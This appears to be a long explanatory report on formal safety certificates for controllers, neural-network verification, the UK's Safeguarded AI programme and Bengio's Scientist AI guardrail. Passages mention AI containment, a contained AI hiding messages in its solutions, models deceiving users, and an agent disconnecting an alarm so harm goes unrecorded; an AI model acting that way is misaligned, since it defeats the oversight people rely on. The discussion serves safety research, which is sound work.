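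P × M ≤ V(start), so P ≤ V(start) / M.

The right-hand side doesn't depend on n, so the bound holds however long the system runs. The same reasoning applies to gambling, which gave martingales their name. If every bet is fair or worse and a gambler can't go into debt, the chance of ever turning £1 into £100 is at most 1%.

### A tank that might overflow

Suppose the water level in a tank starts at 1 and changes by one unit every minute. It rises with probability 0.3 and falls with probability 0.7. At 0 the tank is empty and stays safe for good, and at 10 it overflows. The function V(x) = (7/3)^x works as a certificate, because its expected value after one step is

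0.3 × (7/3)^(x+1) + 0.7 × (7/3)^(x−1) = (7/3)^x × (0.7 + 0.3) = (7/3)^x.

V starts at 7/3 and is about 4,784 when the tank overflows. The chance of an overflow is at most the ratio of these numbers, which is about 0.00049, or 1 in 2,050.

The exact chance is about 0.00028. The bound is higher because V is 1 when the tank is empty, while the derivation assumed only that V is at least 0. Subtracting 1 from V everywhere gives a function that still meets all three conditions and whose bound equals the exact chance. *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees* (Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues, 2022) uses a similar adjustment to tighten the bounds for much more complicated functions.

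Suppose the level actually rises with probability 0.4. The chance of an overflow is then about 0.0088, some 18 times the certified bound of 0.00049. The proof contains no error, but its second condition is false for the real tank, where (7/3)^x grows by 19% on average at each step. An engineer could easily make this mistake by watching the tank for 20 minutes, counting six rises and estimating the probability at 0.3. When the true probability is 0.4, the level rises six times or fewer in 20 minutes about a quarter of the time.

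A more cautious engineer could use (3/2)^x − 1 instead. This function doesn't rise on average for any upward probability up to 0.4, even if the probability changes from minute to minute, so it certifies a bound of 0.0088 for the whole range. Using a range of probabilities instead of a single value is an example of imprecise probability. Here it makes the bound about 32 times as high as the exact chance of failure when the upward probability is 0.3.

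The example also depends on the tank being safe for good once it is empty. If the level always went back up to 1, the tank would be certain to overflow eventually, so only a bound for a limited period would be possible. In 100 minutes the level can leave 0 at most 50 times, and V − 1 rises by 4/3 each time. Adding these rises to the starting value of 4/3 gives 68, so the chance of an overflow in that period is at most 68/4,783, or about 1.4%. A power grid is more like this second tank, because it never reaches a state from which a blackout is impossible. *Time-Varying Reach-Avoid Control Certificates for Stochastic Systems* (2026) covers both fixed and unlimited periods for systems with polynomial equations.

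### Training a network to be the certificate

Guessing a suitable function is easy for the tank but very hard for a pendulum whose motor is controlled by a neural network. Žikelić and colleagues therefore train a second network, called a neural certificate, to serve as V. They want to prove that the system reaches a target region without first entering an unsafe one, with probability at least p. V must be at most 1 in every starting state and at least 1/(1 − p) in every unsafe state, so for p = 90% it must be at least 10 there. Outside the target, V must also fall on average by at least some fixed amount at each step. Otherwise the system could stay safe but never reach the target.

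Two programs, a learner and a verifier, take turns. The learner trains the controller and the certificate together on a sample of states, penalising them wherever a condition fails. The verifier then searches for a violation at any state, including those outside the sample. If it finds one, the learner adds this counterexample to its sample and trains again. The loop ends when the verifier finds no violation or time runs out.

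Position and speed vary continuously, so the verifier can't try every state. Instead, it covers them all by checking a stricter condition at a finite number of grid points. It first calculates a limit on how quickly the networks' outputs can change as the state changes. Suppose this limit means that the average fall in V can differ by at most 0.05 between a grid point and any state near it. If V falls by 0.06 on average at the grid point, it must fall by at least 0.01 on average at every nearby state.

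Žikelić and colleagues tested this on three simulated systems, each with two state variables, and allowed up to three hours per run. Both networks had two hidden layers of 128 units.

| System | Certified chance of success | With an older method that ignores safety during training |
|---|---|---|
| Simple linear system | 93.3% | 83.4% |
| Inverted pendulum | 92.1% | 47.9% |
| Avoiding two obstacles | 90.4% | No certificate |

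These results certify upper bounds of 7% to 10% on the failure rate, while the template in Dalrymple's thesis allows at most 1 in 10,000. The real rates may be much lower, but a gatekeeper could rely only on the certified bounds.

In a second experiment, Žikelić and colleagues started with poorly trained controllers. They couldn't certify any of the three systems by training only the certificate and keeping the controller fixed. When they trained the controller too, they certified 96.7% for the linear system and 80.9% for obstacle avoidance, but still failed on the pendulum. So the method works best when developers design a controller to be provable, and it may not help with an existing one.

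More recent work uses the same basic approach. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) trains a controller and a certificate together for systems that change continuously instead of in steps.

### Certificates for computer chips

The number of grid points multiplies with every added state variable, as the combinations did for a power grid's batteries. Digital circuits avoid this problem because their states are whole numbers, so a solver can analyse all of them exactly without listing them.

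In *Neural Model Checking* (2024), Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues trained certificates for chip designs, partly with funding from ARIA. One example is a buffer that repeatedly fills with seven packets and then empties. They wanted to prove that it keeps becoming full, however long it runs. The certificate is in effect a countdown to the next time the buffer is full. If the buffer could stay less than full forever, the countdown would fall forever, but it is a whole number that starts at 14 or less and can't go below zero. The result is certain rather than probabilistic.

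The certificates were tiny networks, with hidden layers of eight and five neurons. With a limit of five hours per task, the method completed 180 of 194 tasks based on ten common designs, compared with 156 for the best commercial tool and 117 and 57 for the two leading academic tools. Training usually succeeded within five minutes, but it got stuck on all ten tasks for a video controller, which the commercial tool solved.

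Checking took longer than training in 97% of the tasks. A checker for Lean only has to follow the steps of a finished proof, but the checker for a neural certificate has to rule out a violation in every possible state. A gatekeeper that accepted neural certificates would therefore need more time than one that accepted Lean proofs, and its trusted base would include a large solver, much as the proofs about the dalek library rely on Z3.

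### Combining certificates

Since larger systems are harder to certify, researchers try to certify their parts separately. In *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees*, Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2023) divided a task into stages. A simulated agent had to cross a square of nine rooms between opposite corners without hitting a wall, while random noise disturbed its movements. Their earlier method couldn't certify any controller for the whole journey. They then trained a controller and a certificate for each passage between rooms, with a four-hour limit for each, and a program chose the best route.

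The best route had three stages, with certified success rates of 72.3%, 61.5% and 74.5%. The agent must complete all three in sequence, so the certified rate for the whole route is their product, about 33%. This is the first guarantee for the whole task, but a weak one. The agent never hit a wall in the plotted runs, so its real success rate is probably much higher.

Žikelić and colleagues also tightened the bound by taking into account the minimum number of steps the system needs to reach an unsafe state. Suppose V starts at 1, is 100 in unsafe states and shrinks by 1% on average at every step, and the system needs at least 200 steps to reach an unsafe state. The older bound on the chance of failure is 1%, and the new one is 0.13%. Long tasks need such improvements because, for a task with 100 stages to fail less than once in 10,000 attempts, each stage can fail only about once in a million.

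The parts of a power grid run at the same time and affect one another, so multiplying isn't enough. *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning* (Capucci and Myers, 2026) gives general rules for combining certificates in such cases. Each part comes with an assumption about its inputs and a guarantee about its outputs. Engineers can combine the certificates if the guarantees, together with their assumptions about the outside world, imply every part's assumption. The earlier example of a lockdown and a power grid has this form.

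For Lyapunov functions the rule involves quantities. Suppose A and B measure how far two neighbouring generators are from their normal states. Left alone, each measure falls at a rate equal to its own size. But the generators disturb each other, which pushes A up at a rate of at most half of B, and B up at a rate of at most half of A. The total then changes at a rate of at most

(−A + B/2) + (−B + A/2) = −(A + B)/2.

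The total still falls, so A + B is a Lyapunov function for the pair. If each push could be 1.2 times the other generator's measure, the total could rise at a rate of 0.2 × (A + B), and two generators that are each stable alone could be unstable together. Capucci and Myers track how much of the natural fall each connection uses up, which they call "slack". The combined certificate works only if some of the fall is left over.

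They also prove that a certificate for a simplified model carries over to a detailed one, as long as every step of the detailed model corresponds to a step of the simplified one. This could let engineers certify a grid without examining every household. The work is still theoretical, and Capucci and Myers leave practical tools and the extension to supermartingale certificates for later. A grid with random breakdowns would need both.

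### How large are the networks that people can verify?

Every year since 2020, research groups have entered their verifiers in an international competition. Each verifier receives a network, a formal specification and a time limit, and must prove that the network meets the specification or find a counterexample. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150. α,β-CROWN, developed by a team led from the University of Illinois, came first in July 2026, as Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

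α,β-CROWN calculates the highest and lowest values that each part of a network can produce for a given range of inputs. If the resulting limits on the output are too loose to settle the question, it splits the problem into cases. Many networks use neurons that output zero for a negative input and pass a positive one on unchanged. If a neuron's input could be anything from −1 to 2, the verifier can treat the negative and positive cases separately. With 30 such neurons there are about a billion combinations. Good limits let the verifier skip most of them, but the number still doubles with each additional neuron.

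The competition's tasks show what researchers now attempt:

| Task | Size | What the verifier has to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision warnings | 300 neurons, 5 inputs | The network gives suitable advice throughout a range of flight conditions |
| Safety certificates for controllers | 2 to 6 state variables | The certificate's conditions hold in every state |
| Vision transformers | 2 or 3 layers | Changing every pixel by up to 1/255 of its range doesn't change the label |
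| VGG-16, an image classifier | 138 million parameters | Slightly changing some or all of the pixels doesn't change the label |

VGG-16 is a large network, but the proof covers only small changes to one particular picture. A safety certificate has to hold in every state, and those control tasks have at most six state variables. The vision transformers are also much simpler than the ones people use, with fewer layers and one standard component replaced. They correctly label only about 60% of images in a test with ten categories.

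Even fairly small image classifiers can be too difficult to verify. For a new set of tasks, researchers gave α,β-CROWN up to 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 checks on six classifiers that had been trained specifically to be certifiable, and 2,994 of the checks still ran out of time. When each pixel could change by up to 8/255, the classifiers labelled about 57% of the original images correctly, and the verifier could certify only about 35%.

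The competition also has a power-grid task, in which a network predicts how to run a set of generators. The verifier checks that the prediction stays close enough to limits on power flow and voltage when demand varies slightly around a known case. The check would be useful to a grid operator, but it covers a single moment, while Dalrymple's controller would have to keep the grid safe as conditions change.

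Like the first proof about the valve program, a proof about a network can fail because many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, while computers round their results. Ladner and colleagues tightened the rules for counterexamples in 2026 because the old allowance for rounding let one program prove a specification while another got credit for refuting it. They say that even under the new rules, a verdict on a case extremely close to the boundary may not hold on every computer.

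Frontier language models are far too large for these methods. Developers rarely publish the sizes of such models, but the proof-writing model DeepSeek-Prover-V2 is almost 5,000 times as large as VGG-16. Even a more powerful verifier would need a specification of what makes an answer harmless, and nobody has one.

One of the competition's tasks does involve language, and it shows how researchers work around this. A language model turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and a small network with 128 hidden units uses the numbers to decide, for example, whether a user is asking if they are talking to a robot. For each of many sentences, researchers generate rewordings and draw a box around the resulting numbers. The verifier has to prove that the small network gives the right answer everywhere in the box. The proof doesn't cover the language model, so a new rewording could produce numbers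 outside the box.

For the smaller controllers that Dalrymple wants to certify, the number of state variables matters more than the number of parameters. A grid with 100 batteries has at least 100 state variables, while the competition's safety certificates cover at most six. Engineers would have to cover most of the remaining variables by combining certificates. In the nine-room experiment, joining three stages left a guaranteed success rate of only 33%.

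## The UK's Safeguarded AI programme: what was funded, dropped and delivered

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) put £59 million into Safeguarded AI, Dalrymple's programme to move from certificates for toy systems to certificates for something like a power grid. The programme began in mid-2024 and is due to end in late 2027. ARIA has cancelled the part that would have developed the AI behind the gatekeeper, dropped a second round of trials on physical systems, and turned to proof tools and software security.

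### Three technical areas and their first teams

ARIA originally split the work into scaffolding, machine learning and real-world applications. Scaffolding meant a language for world models and specifications, and a platform to store them and check proof certificates. The machine-learning team would use frontier AI to help experts build the models and to train controllers that people could verify. Application teams would try the results in settings such as energy networks and clinical trials. When ARIA (2024) opened its first call for researchers, its then chief executive, Ilan Gur, said a proof of concept would "materially change how we think about AI safety". In its theory call, ARIA said it wanted the kind of guarantee that people expect from nuclear power and passenger aviation.

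That call offered £3.5 million. ARIA chose 22 teams and asked them to write a joint, dissertation-length document defining languages in which people and AI systems could write world models, specifications, controllers and certificates. Grants went to Kosoy, whose theory of imprecise probability Dalrymple wanted to use; to Giacobbe, for work on supermartingale certificates; and to Capucci and Myers, for work on the category theory of joining systems. By August 2026 ARIA listed 15 of the projects as active and seven, including Kosoy's, as closed. It gave no reasons, and some of the closed projects may have finished.

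In early 2025 ARIA offered another £14.2 million for three to six teams of software developers to build the platform and its user interface, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's funding notice *ARIA*. In a separate call, it invited economists, lawyers and political scientists to study how the technology should be governed. By April 2025 ARIA had also chosen nine application teams, two of them led from Oxford, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025).

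Bengio joined in August 2024 as scientific director, to advise on research and strategy. He was not on the staff list ARIA displayed in October 2026.

### Why ARIA cancelled the machine-learning phase

ARIA planned to give the largest award, £18 million or about 30% of the budget, to one non-profit organisation for the machine-learning work. It first paid up to five teams to spend three and a half months writing full proposals. The winner would have needed strong governance and security.

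ARIA cancelled this in November 2025, shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that every frontier model of the previous twelve months had been more capable than he had expected. Measurements by METR, a non-profit that tests AI capabilities, supported this for the last four or five models. He now thought ordinary commercial models would soon have many of the abilities a dedicated team would have used the money to develop.

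Dalrymple hadn't realised he could stop so late. When he told Ammann and ARIA's chief technology officer that he would more likely than not reject every applicant, the technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple quickly agreed, and so did Gur when they called him.

Dalrymple's forecast was right about software proofs. Claude Fable 5, a general-purpose model, was enough to rebuild most of the dalek library's proof. But the cancelled team was also supposed to work on verifiable controllers, and the case is weaker there. A better language model may help researchers find better methods, but it doesn't by itself make a certificate for a hundred batteries easier to check.

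ARIA moved the £18 million into the proof tools and widened their purpose. Dalrymple had designed them for controllers of physical systems, but he now wanted them to cover software, computer hardware, groups of AI agents whose work people can audit, and some less formal kinds of knowledge. He favoured a verified firewall as the first demonstration. Power grids, water systems and air traffic control used to send signals over dedicated wires, but many of these connections now run over the internet, where attackers can reach them. A verified firewall could protect the link between two such sites.

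He also wanted AI companies to train their models with the tools. He expected that a proof checker would be harder for a model to fool during training than a set of tests. ARIA would give the tools away, a large change from 2024, when the plan was to publish the checker but keep the machine learning secret.

### The second applications call and a falsified hypothesis

A few months later ARIA reconsidered the applications too. It cancelled a planned second call for "cyber-physical" systems, in which software controls something physical. It let the nine existing projects run to their scheduled end and said it might extend a few that had done exceptionally well.

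ARIA's explanation, given on its programme page, is that rapid progress had falsified "the hypothesis that high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available". Dual-use AI can help attackers as well as legitimate users. The application teams were meant to demonstrate a safer alternative to a general chat service. Customers would get a controller or a schedule with a guarantee, but outsiders would not get unrestricted use of the powerful model that had produced it. This would reduce the danger only if companies hadn't already released equally powerful models to the public.

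That is a good reason to doubt that one demonstration would change how companies release their models, but a weaker reason to stop building certified controllers. Such a controller could still save a grid operator money on spare turbines, whatever chatbots the public can use. ARIA also argued that guaranteed tools were most urgently needed in cybersecurity, because AI was already making cyberattacks easier.

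### A new director and a new thesis

Dalrymple handed the programme to Ammann in spring 2026, after almost three years in charge, and became its technical adviser. ARIA's directors usually serve for three years, with a possible two-year extension (ARIA, *Term-limited by design*, 2026), so the handover needn't mean that anything had gone wrong. Ammann had helped to run the programme since before it began. ARIA's programme page still named her as director in mid-October, but on 2 December its staff list no longer included her, and ARIA gave no explanation there.

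In May Ammann published a new programme thesis. Under the original, the programme aimed to build agreement that powerful AI should reach the world only through gatekeepers. She now judges that "timely international consensus on a gatekeeper workflow has become less likely". The programme will instead try to make society more resilient, starting with software that AI-assisted attackers can't break into. She also renumbered the technical areas. "Technical Area 2" meant machine learning until 2026 and now means applications, which can confuse readers comparing the two documents.

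Most of the thesis is about the tools. Ammann keeps Dalrymple's aim of a common language for joining different kinds of model, and compares that language to the relational model, which Edgar Codd invented in 1970 and most business databases still use.

The underlying platform would work like a database. An AI agent would have to submit a proof with each new theorem, and the database would store the theorem only if the checker accepted the proof. Each agent would work on its own copy, so thousands could explore different routes at once, and the system would merge their results later. Suppose one agent proves that a grid survives any rise in demand of up to 1,200 megawatts an hour, while another revises the generator model that the proof relies on. Ammann wants the system to show which condition the merged model would violate, whereas software for merging ordinary files shows which lines of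 text differ.

People then have to check what the proofs don't cover. As proofs become easier to produce, the trusted base becomes mostly specifications and assumptions. Ammann wants interfaces that draw attention to hidden assumptions and awkward borderline cases. One of her open questions is how useful the AI agents will be if they turn out to be badly aligned. The checker can reject their false proofs but can't make them search for useful ones.

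### What Dalrymple believes now

Dalrymple still defends the engineering. In *Alignment with Awakening*, a 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, he said the idea was to treat unsafe AI "kind of like uranium" and put it in a containment vessel, never to prove a powerful AI safe. Today the vessel is usually an isolated computer with a coding agent inside, and only proved software or small neural networks come out.

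To stop a contained AI from hiding messages in its solutions, he would add tiebreakers to the specification, fifty if necessary, until only one solution is correct. He estimates that tasks worth 5% to 12% of GDP could eventually be done this way.

He has given up the political premise of his 2022 design, which was that countries would agree to use powerful AI only in safe ways. He thinks this stopped being realistic once China set out to make advanced chips without depending on ASML, the Dutch company whose machines the leading chipmakers need. He still thinks agreements to limit misuse are possible, for example by keeping the strongest models behind filters. He now expects both rogue AIs and many well-behaved ones, and wants formal proofs to help the well-behaved ones trust one another and defend people together.

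This plan needs many AIs with good values, and Dalrymple believes they are arriving. In January 2026 he debated this in *Dialogue* with Gabriel Alfour, a critic of his new view. Dalrymple argued that the most efficient way for a model to become very capable is to learn almost all human concepts and correct their inconsistencies, and that a model which does this also learns what it means to be good. He thought frontier models had passed this point between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5. According to the podcast's AI-written introduction, his estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe fell from above 70% in 2022 to below 5%.

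Alfour replied that neither people nor language models have discovered any such general concept of goodness. He finds that models give contradictory moral answers depending on the question's wording, and that people who spend hours with them mostly hear their own outlook reflected back. Dalrymple accepted that models in 2026 still often try to deceive their users. He also admitted that he had regained his confidence by talking to the models, and that he would have found this very suspicious in 2024. On the podcast he said he could not pass the evidence on to others.

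Evidence that can't be shared is a poor basis for public policy and gives nobody else a reason to drop the guarantee. Others who follow the field found the change surprising. Vendrov, in *Ivan Vendrov's Shortform*, called the recent writings "quite strange and under-discussed", coming from somebody who previously had one of the most complete plans for addressing the danger.

His newer advice is also hard to reconcile with his earlier advice. He now tells AI companies not to train models by rewarding answers that an automatic verifier accepts, because he blames this kind of training for the dishonesty of OpenAI's model o3. But in November 2025 he recommended training a model on a proof checker's verdicts, which is the same kind of training. He could answer that a proof checker is much harder to cheat than most verifiers, but that helps only if the specifications are good, as Tan's experiments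 showed.

### Eight security projects

In May 2026 ARIA published a £20 million call for proposals in cybersecurity, based on the argument that software should favour the defender. An attacker who only sends data to a machine has to find an input that makes it do something its designers didn't intend. If the designers can specify all the behaviour they want to allow, and prove that the program stays within it, no such input exists. HACMS, an earlier programme at the American defence research agency DARPA, had shown that verified software could withstand expert attackers.

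ARIA excludes phishing, badly configured systems, tampering with suppliers, and physical attacks such as measuring a chip's power use. It estimates that the remaining attacks cause 30% to 40% of the worldwide cost of cybercrime. Even perfect proofs for every program would therefore leave more than half the losses, though they would let defenders concentrate on the other attacks.

Labour was the old obstacle to verifying software. Engineers needed about 27 person-years to verify the 9,300 lines of seL4, an operating-system core. ARIA expects its teams to have two to four members, and at the seL4 rate a team of three could verify only about 1,300 lines in fifteen months. The projects can succeed at the scale ARIA wants only if AI does most of the proving. Each team can therefore spend up to £200,000 on computing in an average eight-week sprint, or about £1.6 million over the fifteen months,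 out of an award of £2.5 million to £3.5 million.

In the first six weeks of a sprint, a "blue team" builds a component and proves properties of it. An independent "red team", which has watched the development from the start, then has one week to break it. The blue team spends the last week studying the results and choosing a harder target. The red team's job includes finding what the specifications left out. But a week is short when the same red team has to attack every blue team's system, and real attackers can take as long as they like.

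ARIA had planned to fund three to six blue teams and one red team. By early December it was funding eight projects with £22 million. The projects are supposed to prove properties of production-grade software and hardware. ARIA's published summary mentions two specific targets.

Of the announced targets, the containment of AI agents is the closest to the original programme, since Dalrymple's design requires a verified container in which a powerful AI can work. A proof could show, for instance, that an agent can reach the network only through an approved channel, but not that what the agent sends through it is harmless.

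The other is the code on millions of Android devices. A bug in that code exposes every device that runs it, so one successful proof could protect many people.

The call gives a wider range of examples, including equipment at the edge of infrastructure networks, the software that runs AI models, and proof checkers themselves. Ammann added operating systems, browsers and compilers in SoTA Letters' *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, an open letter to possible applicants. She particularly wanted components that operators can fit to old systems, because defenders often know about a bug long before they can safely install the fix. She acknowledged that getting the specification right for a real system "remains genuinely hard".

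The first projects were to start on 1 September 2026 and all are to finish by the end of November 2027, which leaves time for about eight sprints. A team that started on schedule reached the end of its first sprint in late October. ARIA is still looking for more blue teams. Innovate UK Business Connect listed 31 October as the deadline for one batch of applications, with decisions due on 30 November. Teams that join later get fewer sprints, and ARIA has said it may make no awards in some rounds.

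### What exists so far

Most of what ARIA describes is still an aim, and it helps to keep the two apart:

| Part of the programme | What exists | What ARIA still hopes for |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | Separate results by funded researchers, such as certificates for chip designs | One shared language for models, specifications and certificates |
| Platform | Kolm, an early proof database designed to work with Lean | A toolkit that large numbers of AI agents can use |
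| Physical systems | Models of pharmaceutical supply chains | AI with a guarantee, working in a real supply chain or grid |
| Security | Eight funded projects | Proved components in everyday use |

The theory has produced mathematical results, including the chip certificates of Giacobbe and colleagues and the combination rules of Capucci and Myers. According to the podcast's notes, the joint document would run to hundreds of pages and was due in September 2026, but ARIA's programme page didn't list it in early December. According to the same notes, the theory and Kolm are on track to give usable tools by the end of 2027.

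ARIA has described the pharmaceutical project, SAILS, in more detail than any other application. Dei Vilkinsons and Ciaran Morinan, who run the start-up HASH, lead the project. Their team interviewed more than 80 people who work in drug supply chains, built a library and mathematical models of how those chains operate, and worked out where a guaranteed AI system would be most useful. They are now developing systems with industrial partners to cut costs and deliver more drugs on time.

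This is useful preparation, and interviewing 80 practitioners is a sensible way to find out what belongs in a world model. But ARIA reports no certificate for an AI system that runs part of a supply chain, and no measured savings. A certificate would also have to cover disruptions such as a factory closing or a hospital ordering far more than usual. Neither the thesis nor the programme page names an outside organisation that relies on the programme's tools.

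### Has ARIA given up the guarantee?

One reading of these changes is that ARIA has stopped trying to guarantee that powerful AI is safe. The programme no longer seeks agreement that such AI should act only through gatekeepers, and it cancelled the team that would have developed the gatekeeper's machine learning and the next trials on physical systems. A verified phone or firewall is harder for a rogue AI to attack, but it does not limit what the AI does elsewhere.

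Ammann's description is closer to the second reading, in which ARIA is building the tools first. Her thesis keeps nearly every technical part of Dalrymple's design, including imprecise probability, the backup controller and the comparison with an AI that does nothing. Power grids and medical devices are still on the list of later applications. Starting with software also makes sense, because a program's behaviour is easier to describe completely than a country's electricity demand, and the teams will know within weeks whether a method works.

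The second reading fits the engineering, since a gatekeeper could still come out of this work. The first fits the strategy, since ARIA no longer has a plan for getting everyone to use one. ARIA can therefore promise safety only for systems whose owners choose to adopt the programme's tools, and nothing in the programme stops an AI company from releasing an unrestricted model.

Even the engineering case depends on showing that a neural network can run a real physical system with a certificate that engineers believe. Nobody has yet funded that work, and the eight security projects won't show this. Ammann raises the possibility of another call for applications in 2027. The programme ends that December, so a team chosen in the spring would have perhaps eight months to build a world model, train a controller and prove something about it.

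## Bengio's Scientist AI: a predictor that vetoes risky actions

Dalrymple wanted people to review every part of the world model before a proof could rely on it. Bengio, who advised ARIA's programme, would let an AI learn the model from data. This AI, which he calls the Scientist AI, would have no goals and would only answer questions, by giving the probability that a statement is true. When a separate AI agent (a system that acts in pursuit of a goal) proposed an action, such as sending an email or opening a valve, the Scientist AI would estimate the chance of harm. Ordinary code would block the action if the estimate was too high.

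*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) presents Scientist AI as an alternative to the general-purpose agents that the leading companies are building. Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, in June 2025 to build this alternative. In *Introducing LawZero*, he asked whether it is still wise to build machines that imitate people, including their capacity for deception, as machines approach or pass human ability. LawZero researchers Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues divide agency into intelligence, goals and the means to act, and they want a system with a great deal of intelligence, no goals and few means to act.

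LawZero's *The Scientist AI* compares its predictor to the laws of physics. Gravity pulls an apple to the ground in the same way no matter who is asleep under the tree. But unlike gravity, a neural network is trained, and it might pick up goals while it learns to predict. So the proposal needs two arguments, one that a good predictor's estimates can limit harm and another that training won't produce a predictor with aims of its own.

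### When nobody knows which theory is true

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) made the first argument in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* They start with a list of theories about the world. Each theory assigns a probability to every possible observation and a chance of harm to every action. Each also has a weight for how plausible it is. After every observation, Bayes' rule multiplies each theory's weight by the probability the theory gave to that observation, then rescales the weights so they add up to 1.

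Bengio and colleagues compare the theories to a committee of wise people, one of whom is right, though nobody knows which. If we take a weighted average of their estimates, the others may outvote the member who is right. Always believing the most pessimistic member would be safe, but it might block almost everything. Bengio and colleagues compromise by believing the most pessimistic member who is still plausible.

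Suppose an agent that runs a chemical plant wants to heat a reactor, and the guardrail blocks any action with more than a 1% chance of causing an explosion. Three theories fit the plant's records:

| Theory | Weight | Chance of explosion | Weight × chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reactor is sound | 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.0009 |
| A relief valve sometimes sticks | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.0018 |
| The tank holds the wrong chemical | 0.01 | 0.6 | 0.0060 |

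The average is the sum of the last column, 0.0087, so a guardrail that uses the average lets the agent heat the reactor. A cautious guardrail might instead use the worst theory with a weight above 0.05. Here that is the sticking-valve theory, which gives a 0.02 chance of harm, so the guardrail blocks the action.

The cautious guardrail excludes the wrong-chemical theory, although that theory accounts for more than two-thirds of the average. If the limit were 3% instead of 1%, both guardrails would allow the action, even though the true chance of an explosion would be 60% if the tank held the wrong chemical. The cautious rule's safety therefore depends on how likely it is to exclude the true theory.

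### The theorem and its price

The exact rule in the 2024 paper ranks the theories from heaviest to lightest. It keeps a theory if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of that theory and all the heavier ones. With α = 0.05, this keeps the sound reactor and the sticking valve and drops the wrong chemical, as before. The main theorem is that if

α < δ × (the true theory's weight before any data),

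then with probability at least 1 − δ, for every action and at every time,

true chance of harm ≤ the highest chance of harm under any theory kept.

The proof uses the same gambling argument as the supermartingale certificates for controllers. Let W be 1 divided by the true theory's current weight. On average, W never rises. Suppose a coin is fair, but an observer gives equal weight to the theory that it is fair and the theory that it lands heads 80% of the time. W starts at 2. One toss changes it to 2.6 if the coin lands heads and to 1.4 if it lands tails, so the average is still 2.

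The chance that W ever grows by a factor of 1/δ is therefore at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's weight never falls below δ times its starting weight, and that product is more than α. Since all the weights sum to 1, a theory with a weight above α stays on the list. The most pessimistic theory on the list is then at least as pessimistic as the true one.

This proof doesn't require the observations to be independent, so it still holds when the agent's actions affect what it sees next. Bengio and colleagues show separately that, with enough independent observations, it is safe to use the theory with the largest product of weight and harm. In the reactor example, that is the wrong-chemical theory, which gives a 60% chance of an explosion. The result doesn't establish how much data is enough.

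Both results assume that the true theory is on the list with a starting weight above zero. A longer list makes this more plausible but weakens the guarantee. If the true theory starts with a weight of one half, an α just below 0.05 gives a guarantee that holds with about 90% probability. If there are a million equally plausible theories, the same guarantee requires an α below one in ten million. The guardrail would then have to take into account almost any theory that the data hadn't thoroughly refuted, and some of those theories would imply that nearly every action is dangerous.

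Taking the worst case over a set of theories is similar to Dalrymple's use of imprecise probability. The main difference is that people choose the set in his design, while here the set depends mostly on the data.

### Ten arms and an explosion

Bengio and colleagues tested the rules on a simulated gambling machine with ten arms. The agent can see which of ten features each arm has. An arm's average reward is the number of its features that are on a hidden list, and random noise is added to every pull. Each of the 2^10 = 1,024 possible hidden lists is a theory, so the true theory is always among them.

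If a reward is above a certain threshold, the machine explodes and the episode ends. The threshold is roughly what the best arm pays on average, so the most rewarding arms are also the most dangerous. Bengio and colleagues chose this to resemble a business whose profits conflict with safety. An episode lasts at most 25 pulls, and they ran 10,000 episodes:

| Guardrail | Result |
|---|---|
| Uses the true theory | Almost no explosions with a low limit on risk, but many with a limit of 10% |
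| Averages over the theories | No explosions with a low limit, frequent ones with a higher limit |
| Worst plausible theory, α near 0 | Blocked almost everything, so few explosions and little reward |
| Worst plausible theory, α near 1 | Blocked very little, so frequent explosions |
| Worst plausible theory, α in between | Similar to averaging, sometimes better and sometimes worse |

The experiment gives little reason to prefer the cautious rule to a plain average. The theorem guarantees safety with 95% probability here only if α is below about 1 in 20,000, and with α near 0 the guardrail hardly let the agent play. The larger values of α that allowed useful play came with little or no guarantee.

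Even the guardrail that was given the true probabilities of harm failed when the limit was 10%, because small risks add up. If each of 25 pulls has a 10% chance of causing an explosion, the chance of at least one is about 93%. To keep the total risk below 1%, the limit for each pull would have to be about 0.04%. An agent that takes thousands of actions a day would need a far lower limit.

The cautious rule has an advantage that this experiment didn't test. Suppose one theory predicts whether harm happens, and another predicts whether an alarm records it. As long as the alarm works, the data can't distinguish them. An agent guided by the alarm theory could disconnect the alarm and count the result as safe. With a small enough α, the guardrail keeps both theories, so it can block the first attempt to disconnect the alarm, provided that tampering counts as harm under the harm theory. After a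 successful attempt, the records would begin to wrongly favour the alarm theory.

Bengio and colleagues list several problems they would have to solve before using this method outside a simulation. Nobody can list every theory of the real world, so a neural network would have to estimate the probabilities of theories and search for the worst plausible one. Someone would have to turn a plain-language description of harm into an event that can be given a probability. An agent might also learn to find actions whose risk the network underestimates.

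### How to train a predictor without giving it goals

The network that estimates the risk could itself be dangerous if it had goals and gave false estimates to further them. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* that a particular way of training makes this very unlikely. They think hidden goals in today's models come from developers first training models to imitate people, who have goals, and then rewarding them for answers that people like.

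To deal with imitation, LawZero would label the training data. Only direct measurements, the outputs of computations and proved statements would count as facts. Any other statement would be recorded as something somebody said. For example, "The Earth is constantly accelerating upward" would appear in the data as a claim made on the Flat Earth Society's website in 2025. The predictor would have to estimate the probability that the claim is true while trying to explain why someone made it. A user could then ask what is true instead of what a person would say. A pretrained language model hasn't learned this distinction, so LawZero wouldn't start from one.

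The predictor is trained to match the probabilities that Bayes' rule would give, starting from a broad set of theories and a fixed dataset. It may work in steps. A component called the Explainer proposes intermediate statements, such as the lines of a proof sketch, and the predictor estimates how likely each is to be true. People can read these statements afterwards.

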